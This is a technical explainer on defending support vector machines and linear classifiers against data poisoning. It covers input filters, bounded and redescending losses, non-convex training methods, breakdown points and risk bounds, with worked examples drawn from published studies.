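| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

The permitted region is about four times as wide as the gap between the classes on MNIST 1–7, and about a hundred times as wide on Enron. Filtered Enron omits the 3% of Enron points nearest the decision boundary. It has the lowest clean error in the table but the largest increase in error under poisoning, so high accuracy on clean data does not imply robustness to poisoning.

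Shrinking the allowed region gives limited protection. When Suya and colleagues applied the sphere and slab filters to Enron, class separation relative to region size rose from 0.01 to 0.11, but separation relative to the classes' spread stayed as poor as before. The attack still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, compared with 2.9% to 34.8% without the filters.

Better features may help more. In another experiment, Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from several neural networks, and confined each feature to its range in the clean data. With better networks, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage. The correlation between the increase in error and each ratio was −0.98. The experiment covered only a few networks, and the researchers stress that they have shown correlation, not causation.

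Datasets also differ greatly in how many points an attacker needs. In *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020) calculated the minimum number of attack points needed to produce particular SVMs that their attacks had produced. One of these SVMs, with about 10% error on MNIST-1-7, takes at least 3,850 attack points, compared with 13,007 clean ones. Another, with about 10% error on Dogfish, takes at least 15, compared with 1,800 clean ones.

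### Attacks that change only labels

Boxes and normalisation cannot detect an attacker who changes only the labels. Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, asked how many labels an attacker must change before some linear classifier fits all the new labels and puts a chosen test input in the class the attacker wants. They proved that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete, so they calculated upper and lower bounds instead.

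For the upper bound, they add many copies of the test input with the attacker's label, train a classifier, and count the original training points that it misclassifies. Changing the labels of those points is enough to give the test input the attacker's label. Across 15 datasets, the average upper bound ranged from 1% to 31% of the training labels. In a dataset of handwritten digits with 1,404 training points, changing two labels was enough to make the classifier label one particular 0 as a 4. The lower bounds averaged less than one label on 11 of the datasets, so the true numbers could be much smaller than the upper bounds.

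However, the definition requires only that a suitable classifier exist, and the victim's training may produce a different one. When Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on the altered digit labels, the classifiers put the test input in the attacker's class only 17% of the time on average, but on several text datasets the attack nearly always worked.

Bounding the inputs still limits the effect of changed labels on a regularised SVM, because it limits how far each training example can move the weights. With unit-length inputs and λ = 0.1, changing two of 1,404 labels moves a prediction by at most 0.014, so it can only change the predicted class of inputs that are already almost on the boundary. Changing 31% of the labels could move a prediction by 3.1. The sphere and slab filters may also catch some changed labels, because they compare each input with the centre of its labelled class.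 Koh and colleagues found that attacks that only flipped labels did much less damage under their filters than attacks that also chose the inputs.

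## What does a bounded loss add, and what does it cost to train?

A bounded kernel or a limit on the features keeps Φ(x) short. A bounded loss can reduce the slope, the other factor in a point's push, to zero for badly fitted points, but it makes training harder.

### Bounded value, bounded slope and redescending slope

Three properties are easy to confuse:

- *Bounded value*: the loss never exceeds a ceiling B, however wrong the prediction.
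- *Bounded slope*: the loss may grow for ever, but never faster than a fixed rate L.
- *Redescending slope*: the slope falls back towards zero for very badly fitted points, so they stop pulling on the model.

The table compares five losses in terms of r = 1 − y·f(x), the amount by which the margin falls short of 1. With labels of ±1, r has the same size as the error y − f(x), so regression losses such as Huber's also work for classification. Each cell gives the loss, then the size of its slope.

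| Loss | Formula | Margin 1 | Margin 0 | Margin −1 | Margin −10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, r) | 0; 0 or 1 | 1; 1 | 2; 1 | 11; 1 |
| Huber | r²/2 up to r = 1, then r − 1/2 | 0; 0 | 0.5; 1 | 1.5; 1 | 10.5; 1 |
| Ramp | min(1, max(0, r)) | 0; 0 or 1 | 1; 0 or 1 | 1; 0 | 1; 0 |
| Geman–McClure | r²/(1 + r²) | 0; 0 | 0.5; 0.5 | 0.8; 0.16 | 0.99; 0.0015 |
| Welsch | 1 − exp(−r²/2) | 0; 0 | 0.39; 0.61 | 0.86; 0.27 | 1.00; under 10⁻²⁵ |

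At a corner the slope jumps, so the table shows the slope on both sides. The last two losses also have a scale that the designer must choose. The scale is τ in the Geman–McClure loss, r²/(τ + r²), and σ in the Welsch (or correntropy) loss, 1 − exp(−r²/(2σ²)). The table uses τ = σ = 1.

The hinge and Huber losses have a bounded slope but no ceiling. The ramp, Geman–McClure and Welsch losses have a bounded slope and a ceiling, and they also redescend. The loss log(1 + r²) redescends, with its slope falling from 1 at r = 1 to 0.18 at r = 11, but it has no ceiling. The 0–1 loss, which assigns 1 to every point with a margin below 1 and 0 to the rest, has a ceiling, but it jumps between the two values, so its slope is unbounded.

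Under a redescending loss, an attack point affects the fit most when the model fits that point only moderately badly. The Geman–McClure loss in the table is steepest at r = 0.58, where the point has a margin of 0.42 and the model still classifies it correctly. The attacker therefore gains little from absurd points and more from plausible ones.

### One distant point against a convex loss

A convex loss cannot redescend unless it is constant. Suppose its slope has size s₀ > 0 at some prediction. The slope of a convex function never decreases from left to right, so the loss stays at least that steep as the prediction moves further in the direction that raises it. A badly fitted point therefore always pushes with a force of at least s₀·√k(x, x)/(2λn). If the length of Φ(x) is unbounded, the attacker can make this force as large as necessary.

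For example, suppose there are 99 honest points, each either at x = 1 with label +1 or at x = −1 with label −1. A linear SVM f(x) = wx, trained without an offset at λ = 0.1, learns w = 1, which gives every honest point a margin of 1. An attacker then adds one point at x = R with label −1. While this point violates the margin, it pulls w down with strength R, and the 99 honest points together can pull w up with strength at most 99. The attack changes nothing up to R = 79, but it reduces w to 0 at R = 99. At R = 100, w is −0.01 and the SVM misclassifies all 99 honest points.

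Yu, Yang and colleagues (2010) state in *Relaxed Clipping* that every non-constant convex loss has unbounded sensitivity to a single outlier. This is compatible with the guarantee for bounded kernels, which covers every convex loss with a bounded slope, because the two results make different assumptions about leverage. The guarantee assumes that the length of Φ(x) never exceeds κ, while Yu and colleagues let the attacker choose any length. They acknowledge this exception and cite Christmann and Steinwart for it.

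In the example, an RBF kernel would give the attack point the same length as a clean one. Replacing one point in 100 could then move a prediction by at most 0.1. Clipping the feature to between −1 and 1 would also reduce the attacker's pull from 100 to 1.

### When a bounded loss is redundant

A bounded loss helps most where the attacker has leverage. Under the ramp loss, the solution w = 1 in the example has a training objective of 0.11, with 1/100 from the attack point and 0.1 from the penalty. The reversed solution misclassifies 99 points, which contribute 0.99 to its objective. These figures hold however far away the attack point lies, so the global optimum stays at w = 1.

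With a bounded kernel and adequate regularisation, a bounded loss may add little. The hinge and ramp losses have the same maximum slope, so the limit on a single point's push is the same for both. *Trading Convexity for Scalability* (Collobert, Sinz and colleagues, 2006) compared the two losses using an RBF kernel. On handwritten digits with 10% label noise, both gave a test error of 0.5%. On the three other datasets, their errors differed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Label noise of this kind is much milder than a planned attack, but the result fits the theory that the kernel had already removed the leverage.

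A bounded loss can still help where a small λ or a large contamination fraction weakens the guarantee for the hinge loss. With a bounded loss, mislabelled points in the middle of a large honest cluster lose their influence once the model classifies the cluster correctly. An attack point that the model fits well keeps its influence under either loss, and Koh and colleagues built attacks of this kind.

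A bounded loss can even make the solution less stable. Suppose 99 training points lie at x = 1, 50 labelled +1 and 49 labelled −1, again with λ = 0.1. The hinge loss gives w = 0.05. The ramp loss gives w = 1, because its loss on the minority is capped and the objective is lowest when the majority is fitted fully. If the attacker flips one label from +1 to −1, the hinge solution moves to −0.05 and the ramp solution jumps to −1. The hinge solution's change of 0.1 is the most that the stability theorem allows, but the theorem requires convexity and so does not cover the ramp loss. Whole datasets are seldom so evenly split, but under an RBF kernel a small region with few, contradictory points can be.

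### Clipping as a choice of which points to ignore

Yu and colleagues make any convex loss ℓ bounded by clipping it at 1, as the ramp loss does for the hinge loss. Their method rests on an identity:

**min(1, ℓ) = min over ρ in [0, 1] of ρℓ + 1 − ρ.**

The expression on the right is a straight line in ρ with slope ℓ − 1, so its minimum lies at one end. If ℓ is below 1, the best choice is ρ = 1 and the value is ℓ. If ℓ is above 1, the best choice is ρ = 0 and the value is 1. Training with the clipped loss therefore means minimising

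(1/n) Σᵢ [ρᵢ ℓ(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) + 1 − ρᵢ] + λ‖f‖²

over the function f and the weights ρᵢ together. In other words, the learner may ignore any training point for a fixed charge of 1, and has to decide which points to ignore.

For fixed weights this is an ordinary convex problem, and for a fixed f the best weights can be computed directly, so an obvious method is to alternate between the two. However, the first choice of which points to ignore then tends to persist. Each update sets every weight to 0 or 1, unless the point's loss is exactly 1. A point with weight 0 has no effect on the next model, so it is included again only if a model trained without it happens to fit it. The points with weight 1 pull the model towards themselves, which keeps their losses low.

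In *Minimizing a Sum of Clipped Convex Functions*, Barratt, Angeris and Boyd (2019) start every weight at 1/2 and move it by only 0.1 per round, up if the point's loss is below the cap and down if it is above. They report that this works better in practice than full alternation. It can still fail against a high-leverage attack point. In the example with the attack point at x = 100, the first model, trained with equal weights, already has w = −0.01. The honest points then have a loss of 1.01, just above the cap, so their weights fall while the attack point's weight rises.

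### A convex relaxation

Yu and colleagues solve an approximate form of the problem for the weights and the model jointly, instead of alternating between them. They replace ρ by η = 2ρ − 1, so that +1 means keeping a point and −1 means ignoring it. They then replace the minimisation over f by its dual, an equivalent maximisation with one variable per training point. For fixed dual variables, the objective depends only on ηᵢ and the products ηᵢηⱼ.

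The next step is to collect these values and products in a matrix M. The objective is linear in M, so it is easy to optimise. The difficulty is that all entries must come from a single list of ±1 choices, which means that M must have rank 1. The relaxation drops this requirement and keeps only the conditions that M has ones on its diagonal and no negative eigenvalues, which makes the problem convex.

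The relaxed problem allows more matrices, so its minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum. If the optimal M has rank 1, the solution is exact. Usually it does not, and a rounding step turns M into a weight between 0 and 1 for each point. A final convex training run with these weights produces the model. The model's objective exceeds the true minimum by at most the gap between that objective and the lower bound.

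Their theorem on outliers has two parts. First, with the losses summed instead of averaged, the relaxed objective at the rounded weights is at most twice the true optimum, which is at most n. Second, if the unclipped loss has a bounded slope, and either the responses or the kernel values are bounded, the final model's objective stays below a finite constant however extreme the outliers are. An SVM classifier meets these conditions even with unbounded inputs, because its labels are always ±1.

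A bounded objective does not imply that the model stays near the clean one. An ordinary hinge-loss SVM also has a bounded objective, yet a single point reversed it in the example above. For classifiers, the evidence that the relaxation resists outliers therefore comes mainly from the experiments and the measured gaps.

In their larger synthetic regression test, Yu and colleagues replaced some of the 200 training points, which had five features each, with extreme random values. The table shows the average error on clean test data over 20 repetitions.

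| Training method | No outliers | 20% outliers | 40% outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared loss | 2.53 | 25.11 | 19.04 |
| Absolute error | 2.53 | 26.52 | 27.14 |
| Huber loss | 2.52 | 12.02 | 12.30 |
| Geman–McClure, local training | 2.53 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Clipped loss, alternating | 2.53 | 2.75 | 2.81 |
| Clipped loss, relaxed | 2.53 | 2.68 | 2.53 |

All three convex losses failed, including the two with a bounded slope, because the outliers had extreme inputs as well as extreme responses. Whether the loss was convex or bounded mattered far more here than the training method. The relaxed solution's objective was within 2% of the lower bound on average.

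In three small demonstrations with a single input feature, local training by alternation found the correct line in only one, while the relaxation found it in all three. In a classification problem where convex losses are known to fail under random label noise, 10% noise gave error rates of 17.7% for logistic regression, 4.3% for alternation and 2.5% for the relaxation. The last two figures had standard deviations of about 3 percentage points over 50 repetitions.

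### The concave-convex procedure

Collobert and colleagues wanted faster SVMs. Every misclassified training point contributes to a hinge-loss SVM, which makes the model slow on large, noisy datasets. They trained with the ramp loss instead, using the concave-convex procedure (CCCP), a general method for objectives that are the sum of a convex part and a concave part. The ramp loss has this form, because it is the difference between two hinges:

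min(1, max(0, 1 − y·f(x))) = max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) − max(0, −y·f(x)).

The algorithm then runs as follows:

1. Train a starting model, usually an ordinary SVM.
2. Mark every training point that has a negative margin.
3. For each marked point, replace the subtracted hinge by its tangent. The point's loss is then constant for all margins up to 1, so the point stops pulling on the model. Unmarked points keep the ordinary hinge loss. Solve the resulting convex problem.
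4. Mark the points again under the new model. Stop if the marks are the same as before, and otherwise return to step 3.

A concave function lies on or below its tangents, so the convex objective in step 3 is never below the true objective, and the two are equal at the current model. Each round therefore lowers the true objective unless the marks stay the same. There are finitely many ways to mark the points, so the algorithm must stop, though not necessarily at the global optimum.

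The example with 99 honest points and one attack point at x = 100 shows how much the result depends on where the algorithm starts. An ordinary SVM trained on all 100 points gives w = −0.01. Under this model, every honest point has a margin of −0.01 and the attack point has a margin of 1. The algorithm marks all 99 honest points and keeps the attack point. The next convex problem again has its minimum at w = −0.01, so the marks do not change and the algorithm stops, having discarded every honest point.

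If the algorithm instead starts from w = 1, the honest points have a margin of 1 and the attack point has a margin of −100. The algorithm marks only the attack point, finds w = 1 again and stops. Both runs use the same data, loss and λ, but they end with objectives of 0.99 and 0.11.

Collobert and colleagues started training from either an ordinary SVM trained on all the data or, to save time, an SVM trained on a subset. A subset of a third of the noisy digits, or a tenth of a census dataset, was enough to match the accuracy of a standard SVM. Training was then more than twice as fast on the digits and four times as fast on the census data. The model for the digits also needed 601 training points to make predictions, instead of 3,317.

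### What the attacker can do to the starting model

The ramp loss resists the distant attack point only at its global optimum. An attacker who cannot move that optimum may still control which local optimum the algorithm reaches. The most common starting point for training is an ordinary SVM fitted to all the data, which is the model that an attack on SVMs distorts. Yu et al. and Collobert et al. tested random outliers and random label noise, so their results don't show how often a deliberate attacker would succeed this way.

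Bounded losses can have many local optima even on tiny datasets. In *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines*, Zhang, Xiu and Qi (2026) describe four points in the plane, two per class, for which the SVM with the 0–1 loss has at least five local solutions. Two of these solutions have exactly opposite weights, and each misclassifies a different point. Zhang, Xiu and Qi also prove that any local solution for the 0–1 loss is a local solution for a ramp loss with suitable settings.

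A small trusted dataset would solve much of the problem, because the defender could train the starting model on it. Without one, the defender can try many small random subsets and keep the result with the lowest objective. In the example, a subset of ten points excludes the attack point 90% of the time, and the algorithm then ends at w = 1. This method is less reliable with larger subsets, because they are more likely to contain poison. With 3% poison, a random subset of 10 points is clean about 74% of the time, a subset of 100 about 5% of the time, and a subset of 1,000 almost never. If the features or the kernel are bounded, a subset containing some poison may still produce a good starting model.

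A lower bound on the objective can show that a solution is good enough, but the bound may be loose. Barratt and colleagues fitted a line to 20 points after flipping the sign of five responses. Their method ignored the outliers and reached an objective of 1.147, and a plot of the whole objective confirmed that this was the global minimum. The lower bound was only 0.533, so without the plot they could not have ruled out a much better solution.

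Newer SVMs are still trained with local optimisation methods. *Support Vector Machine Classifier with Rescaled Huberized Pinball Loss* (Diao, 2025) uses the concave-convex procedure (CCCP) to train an SVM with a new non-convex loss, and *Robust and sparse support vector machine via hybrid truncated loss* (2026) says that bounding the loss makes optimisation harder.

### How hard is it to find the global optimum?

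Training with a bounded loss is very hard in the worst case. Barratt and colleagues show that minimising a sum of clipped convex functions is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time for all inputs unless P = NP. Their proof encodes the subset sum problem, the problem of deciding whether some of the integers in a list add up to zero.

In *Defending SVMs against Poisoning Attacks*, Ding, Yang and Huang (2020) studied a related problem in which an attacker chooses the outliers. The defender knows that at most z of the n points are poisoned and looks for the n − z points that an SVM can separate with the widest margin. They proved that this problem is NP-complete even with one class, where the SVM only has to separate the points from the origin. It differs slightly from training with the ramp loss, which adds a penalty for each ignored point instead of fixing the number of ignored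 points.

The proof translates logical formulas into data. Each variable of the formula becomes a pair of opposite points, and the limit on outliers forces the defender to discard exactly one point from each pair, which sets the variable to true or false. Each clause becomes another point that the defender must keep. The margin reaches a certain width only if the choices satisfy every clause. Ding and colleagues also rule out a fully polynomial approximation scheme, an algorithm that comes within any chosen fraction δ of the best margin in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Coarser approximations remain possible. The construction needs the number of features and the number of outliers to grow with the formula, so it does not show that problems with few features or few outliers are hard.

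Exact training is feasible with few features. For a linear SVM without an offset, each training point divides the possible weight vectors into those that classify it correctly and those that do not. Within a region where none of these classifications change, the set of points at the ramp loss's ceiling is fixed, so training is convex. Exact training can then solve one convex problem per region and keep the best solution. For 1,000 points, there are at most 2,000 regions with two features, but up to about 5 × 10²¹ with ten.

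Mixed-integer solvers give each point a 0-or-1 variable for whether the model ignores it, then rule out large groups of choices at once. *Tightening big Ms in Integer Programming Formulations for Support Vector Machines* (Baldomero-Naranjo, Martínez-Merino and Rodríguez-Chía, 2024) improves this search for the ramp loss by calculating tighter limits on how far each point can violate the margin. On one simulated dataset with 160 points and two features, the new method found the optimum and proved it optimal in under three seconds. After two hours, the solver's own method still had a gap of 52–85% between its best solution and its lower bound. On a dataset of the same size with ten features and weak regularisation, the new method also left a gap of about 52% after two hours.

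Choi, Cepeda and colleagues (2025), in *Rank-one convexification for quadratic optimization problems with step function penalties*, report similar limits for the 0–1 loss. With ten minutes per problem, a commercial solver could not finish any of their problems with 200 points. They therefore developed a convex approximation. They minimise ‖w‖² plus a charge for each point, where c is the full charge for violating the margin. For a point whose margin falls short of 1 by r, the approximate charge is

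2√(cd)·r − d·r² for r between 0 and √(c/d), and c beyond that.

This loss curves downwards and then levels off, so it is not convex. But the penalty ‖w‖² curves upwards, and the method chooses d for each point so that the total stays convex, which requires d to be at most 1/‖x‖². The steepest slope of the loss is 2√(cd), so with this limit on d, the slope times ‖x‖ never exceeds 2√c, however far away the point lies.

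The total objective is convex, but no single point has unlimited influence. The impossibility argument does not apply because it assumes one fixed convex loss for every point, and here the loss depends on where the points lie. It does not apply to the relaxation of Yu and colleagues for a similar reason, since that method chooses a weight for each point.

Choi and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with up to 1,000 points and 30 features. In one setting, about 10% of the points were mislabelled and formed a tight cluster ten times as far out as the centre of the opposite class. The hinge loss did well without outliers but could fail completely with just a few. The convex approximation stayed accurate in all settings. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the number of points but much faster with the number of features, so it suits medical or survey data better than text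 or images.

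## How many points must an attacker control to break a bounded-loss SVM?

A ramp-loss SVM can tolerate one extreme outlier, but like any learner it fails if an attacker controls most of its data. In 1983 the statisticians Donoho and Huber introduced a measure of this tolerance, the *finite-sample breakdown point*. It is the largest share of the data that an attacker can replace with arbitrary values without being able to make an estimate arbitrarily large.

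The mean has a breakdown point of zero because one extreme value can move it arbitrarily far. If an attacker replaces 50 of 101 values, the median stays within the range of the 51 unaltered values, because they are still a majority. An attacker who replaces 51 values can set the median to any number.

### An SVM that ignores a fixed share of its data

Kanamori, Fujiwara and Takeda (2014), in *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machine*, studied the breakdown point of an SVM that discards its worst-fitted points. They started from the ν-SVM, which gives the same classifiers as the ordinary SVM when the settings match. In the ν-SVM, the target margin ρ is set during training instead of being fixed at 1, and the designer sets ν, between 0 and 1, in place of λ. At least a share ν of the training points then affect the solution, so a larger ν means stronger regularisation.

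The robust (ν, μ)-SVM also has a quota μ, the share of points it may ignore. It minimises

½‖f‖² − (ν − μ)ρ + (1/n) Σᵢ ηᵢ max(0, ρ − yᵢ(f(xᵢ) + b))

over the function f, the intercept b, the target ρ and the indicators ηᵢ. Each ηᵢ is 0 or 1, and at most μn of them may be 0.

If the training points are sorted from worst fitted to best for a given classifier, the objective excludes the first μn points and depends only on the margins of the next (ν − μ)n. With 200 points, μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.5, it excludes the 20 worst-fitted points and depends only on the next 80.

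The ramp loss works similarly, but it adds a loss of 1 for each ignored point and doesn't limit how many points can be ignored. If the best ramp-loss model ignores k points, it is also the best model for a learner that can ignore up to k points without penalty, with the same λ and a target margin of 1. But the designer of a ramp-loss SVM doesn't know k in advance, and the attacker can influence it, so theorems that depend on μ don't apply directly to the ramp loss.

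### How the breakdown theorem works

Once the learner has chosen which points to ignore, training finds a weighted average of the kept vectors Φ(xᵢ) in the positive class and another in the negative class that are as close together as possible, with no point given a weight above 2/((ν − μ)n). The difference between these two averages, multiplied by (ν − μ)/2, is f.

The weights in an average must add up to 1, so each class needs at least (ν − μ)n/2 kept points. Suppose the negative class has only k < (ν − μ)n/2 kept points. If f = 0 and b = ρ, every positive point meets the target and each kept negative point has a loss of 2b. The objective is b(2k/n − (ν − μ)), which falls without limit as b grows. Training therefore has no finite solution, and the classifier moves towards labelling everything positive.

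Let r be the smaller class's share of the clean data. The attacker can relabel μn of its rn points, and the learner may then ignore another μn honest points from the same class. That leaves (r − 2μ)n, which is enough if

**ν − μ ≤ 2(r − 2μ).**

Kanamori and colleagues proved that, for μ below r/2, f stays bounded under every replacement of μn points if and only if this inequality holds. When it holds, each class keeps enough clean points to form a permitted average from them alone. The closest pair of permitted averages can't be further apart than the two formed from clean points, so the clean data limit the length of f wherever the attacker puts the other points.

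If μ is r/2 or more, the attacker can replace half of the smaller class and the learner can discard the other half, so no choice of ν gives a guarantee. If the smaller class makes up 5% of the data, a guarantee is possible only when μ is below 2.5%.

With balanced classes (r = 0.5) and μ = 0.1, ν can be as high as 0.7. In a training set of 200, the attack and the quota can reduce one class from 100 points to 60, and ν = 0.7 requires exactly 60. If the smaller class has 30% of the data, it can shrink from 60 points to 20, so the same quota allows ν only up to 0.3.

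The defender can measure r only after the attack. If the smaller class has 40% of the labels and the attacker controls at most 10% of the data, r could be as low as 0.3, so with μ = 0.1 the safe choice is again a ν below 0.3.

Kanamori and colleagues give μ as the exact breakdown point when the inequality holds. To show that the breakdown point can't be higher in general, they construct a dataset whose smaller class has only 2μn + 1 points. The attacker relabels μn + 1 of them and the learner discards the rest. On more balanced data, the same counting argument allows f to survive more than μn replacements.

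### The intercept

Even if f is bounded, a huge intercept b would still put every input in one class. With a bounded kernel, the intercept stays bounded too, provided that ν − μ is strictly less than 2(r − 2μ). The values of f then have a fixed limit at every input, including the attacker's, and once b is well beyond that limit, moving it further only worsens the objective.

With an unbounded kernel, f can be very large at an attack point even though its norm is bounded. Kanamori and colleagues prove full protection for the intercept only if ν − μ is also greater than 2μ. Otherwise, their theorem covers only attacks that replace a share of the data smaller than (ν − μ)/2. With 200 balanced points, μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.2, it covers 9 attack points instead of 20. With r = 0.3 and μ = 0.1, no value of ν gives full protection, because ν − μ would have to be both above and below 0.2. These are limits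 of the proof, and they note that unbounded kernels may do just as well in practice.

### A simulation on spiral data

Kanamori and colleagues tested the inequality on 200 points from two intertwined spirals. For each pair of settings, they replaced μn positive points with random outliers and trained the learner with the true μ. They repeated this 30 times and recorded the largest ‖f‖, the largest intercept and the worst test error.

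With a Gaussian kernel, the norms became large where the settings violated the inequality, and the worst test error approached 50%, which is no better than guessing. The norms followed the same pattern with a linear kernel, but its test errors are not very informative, because a straight line can't separate two spirals and even an SVM trained on clean data was wrong about half the time. The simulation supports using the inequality to choose ν and μ, but it used random outliers, which are a weaker test than a planned attack.

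The theorems also concern the global optimum, while training normally uses a local method such as CCCP. The algorithm in the journal version, *Breakdown Point of Robust Support Vector Machines* (2017), therefore retrains f with the list of ignored points fixed after the local search stops, then adjusts the intercept with f fixed. These steps are meant to guarantee that local solutions stay bounded as well. A local search can still fill the quota with honest points, but it can never ignore more than μn of them, whereas in the earlier ramp-loss example it ignored all 99.

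### Bounded models can still be wrong

Breakdown measures whether the model stays finite, which is a weak requirement for a classifier. In an ordinary SVM without an intercept, f is a sum of n terms, each with norm at most κL/(2λn). So even if the attacker replaces the whole training set, the norm of f is at most κL/(2λ), which is 5 when κ = L = 1 and λ = 0.1. By this measure the SVM never breaks down, although the attacker could reverse every prediction.

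The breakdown point can even be higher for the less robust method. With μ = 0, the robust (ν, μ)-SVM is just the ν-SVM, which has a finite solution as long as ν is at most twice the smaller class's share of the labels. With balanced classes, an RBF kernel and ν = 0.3, the attacker must replace about 35% of the data before the ν-SVM breaks down. With μ = 0.1 and the same ν, the counting argument gives only about 30%, because the learner may discard clean points too. In this example, ignoring outliers therefore lowers the breakdown point, whether or not it improves accuracy.

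In regression, the size of the model is much more informative. An attacker can add a point at x = R with the response cR. If R is large enough, a linear model trained with a convex loss must have a slope near c, and the attacker can make c arbitrarily large. *A Polynomial-time Form of Robust Regression* (Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans, 2012) proved that no non-constant convex loss can prevent this when the kernel is unbounded, even with regularisation. The proof concerns *bounded response*, which requires only that changing one observation can't move the estimate arbitrarily far. A positive breakdown point is a much stronger requirement on large datasets, because the estimate must stay bounded even when some fixed share of the data is changed.

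Bounded losses are far more robust in regression. Yu, Aslan and Schuurmans cite a breakdown point of (n − p)/(2n) for linear regression on n points with p features, which is 47.5% for 100 points and five features. Since minimising such losses exactly is NP-hard, their method solves a convex relaxation in polynomial time, but it guarantees only a bounded response to a single outlier. This compromise is unnecessary with a bounded kernel, because convex losses with a bounded slope then already have a high breakdown point. *Provably robust learning of regression neural networks using β-divergences* (2026) proved that a suitable loss lets regression networks withstand up to 50% contamination, for a broad class of outliers that go to infinity. Least squares has a breakdown point of zero for these networks too.

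A classifier's labels are only ±1, so an attacker can't use them to force a large prediction. A very distant attack point reaches a margin of 1 with a tiny weight, provided the weight has the right sign. The attack therefore rotates the decision boundary without making the weights large.

### Measuring the angle instead

Zhao, Yu and Liu (2018), in *Assessing Robustness of Classification Using an Angular Breakdown Point*, showed this with 200 points in the plane, 100 from each of two overlapping classes. They moved a single positive point about 240 units into the negative side. The SVM's error rose to 44.5%, and that of logistic regression and AdaBoost rose to 45%, compared with about 16% for the best possible classifier. The weight vectors of all three trained classifiers stayed bounded.

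The *angular breakdown point* is the smallest share of training points whose replacement can turn the weight vector at least 90 degrees away from the correct one. For a linear classifier trained on n points with an unbounded loss, such as the hinge or logistic loss, it is 1/n, so an attacker needs to control only one point.

For a loss with ceiling B, the answer depends on the data. Compare the lowest training objective on clean data with the lowest objective among models that point at least 90 degrees away, and call the gap δ. Replacing one point changes any model's average loss by at most B/n, so a few points can't close a large gap. Zhao and colleagues prove that the attacker needs at least

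**nδ/(4B)** points.

For example, a linear SVM with an intercept and λ = 0.1 trains on 50 positive points at x = 1 and 50 negative points at x = −1. Under the ramp loss, the correct model has an objective of 0.1. The lowest objective for a model with w ≤ 0 is 0.5, which it reaches by putting every input in one class. The gap is 0.4, so the attacker needs at least 10 points, whereas one distant point is enough under the hinge loss. Lowering the loss's maximum value doesn't necessarily make the attack harder, because a flatter loss also tends to reduce the gap.

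Zhao and colleagues extended the definition to kernels. Under mild conditions, d attack points suffice if both the loss and the kernel are unbounded and the feature space has d dimensions, however large the training set. For the quadratic kernel (⟨x, x′⟩ + 1)² on two features, d is 6. If either the loss or the kernel is bounded, the number of points needed grows in proportion to n. For a bounded kernel with an unbounded loss, B in the formula becomes the largest loss any model within the norm limit can have. For the hinge loss with an RBF kernel and no intercept, B is about 4.2 at λ = 0.1 and 32.6 at λ = 0.001, so weak regularisation again weakens the guarantee.

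Their tests compared the bounded sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + exp(y·f(x))), with the three unbounded losses. In a linear problem with ten features and 100 training points, a single outlier far enough away rotated the unbounded-loss classifiers by 90 degrees or more in most of 100 runs, but never rotated the sigmoid classifier that far. On breast cancer data, the researchers flipped up to 50 of 100 training labels at random. With 50 labels flipped, the SVM broke down in 48% of runs and the sigmoid classifier in 8%. The 8% figure should be treated with caution, because when half the labels are flipped at random, it is impossible to tell from the training data which class is which. The sigmoid classifier's result must therefore have depended on something else, most likely the separate tuning set, whose labels were correct.

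The theorems for bounded losses again assume the global optimum, and Zhao and colleagues leave the breakdown of local solutions open. The 90-degree criterion also detects failure late, because a classifier can make many errors long before its weight vector has turned that far. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) instead defines breakdown by prediction quality, as the smallest number of added points that ruins the learner's statistical performance.

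## Does a bounded loss keep the test error low when some of the data is poisoned?

A breakdown point is the level of poisoning at which a model fails completely. A bounded loss also limits the test error below that level. The proof takes only a few lines, but it assumes that training finds the global minimum.

### The basic guarantee

Suppose a share ε of the training data comes from the attacker and the rest comes from the clean distribution. Write R(f) for the average loss of f on clean data, also called its clean risk, and A(f) for its average loss on the attack points. Training without a penalty minimises (1 − ε)R(f) + εA(f). Let f̂ be the global minimiser and g any other function that the learner could have chosen. Then

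(1 − ε)R(f̂) + εA(f̂) ≤ (1 − ε)R(g) + εA(g).

If the loss always lies between 0 and B, then A(f̂) is at least 0 and A(g) is at most B. Substituting these values and dividing by 1 − ε gives

**R(f̂) ≤ R(g) + εB/(1 − ε).**

If g is the best available function, the trained model's clean risk is at most εB/(1 − ε) higher than g's. The bound does not depend on where the attacker puts the attack points, so it holds even with an unbounded kernel.

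For the ramp loss, the bound also limits the test error. Every misclassified point has a ramp loss of 1, so the error rate never exceeds the ramp risk. If the best clean ramp risk is 2% and 5% of the data is poisoned, the test error is at most 0.02 + 0.05/0.95, or about 7.3%. The Geman–McClure loss is only 0.5 at the decision boundary, so the error rate can be up to twice the risk, and the same figures give a limit of about 14.5%.

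This version assumes that the attacker adds points. An attacker who replaces points can also choose which honest points to remove. Replacing a share ε changes any function's average loss by at most εB, so f̂ can look better and g worse by up to εB each. The excess risk is then at most 2εB, and the limit in the example rises from 7.3% to 12%. Both bounds limit only the average error, so neither rules out an attack that causes errors only on a few chosen inputs.

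### Regularisation and finite samples

With the penalty λ‖f‖², the same comparison gives

R(f̂) ≤ R(g) + (εB + λ‖g‖²)/(1 − ε),

where R is now the average loss on the N honest training points. The loss on new data may be higher. The attacker influences which function the learner picks, so the allowance for this gap must cover every function that training could produce. As with the hinge loss, the norm of f̂ cannot exceed 1/√λ. For functions within that limit, a standard result from learning theory adds at most

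2κ/√(λN) + 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2N))

to the ramp-loss bound, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here κ needs to limit only the clean inputs.

If λ = 0.01 and the function with 2% ramp risk has norm 1.5, the penalty raises the limit from 7.3% to 9.6%. With a million honest points, κ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the sampling terms raise it further, to about 12%. With only 10,000 honest points, the sampling terms add 23 percentage points. Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic. A smaller λ reduces the penalty but increases the sum of the sampling terms.

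### Where the argument fails for the hinge loss

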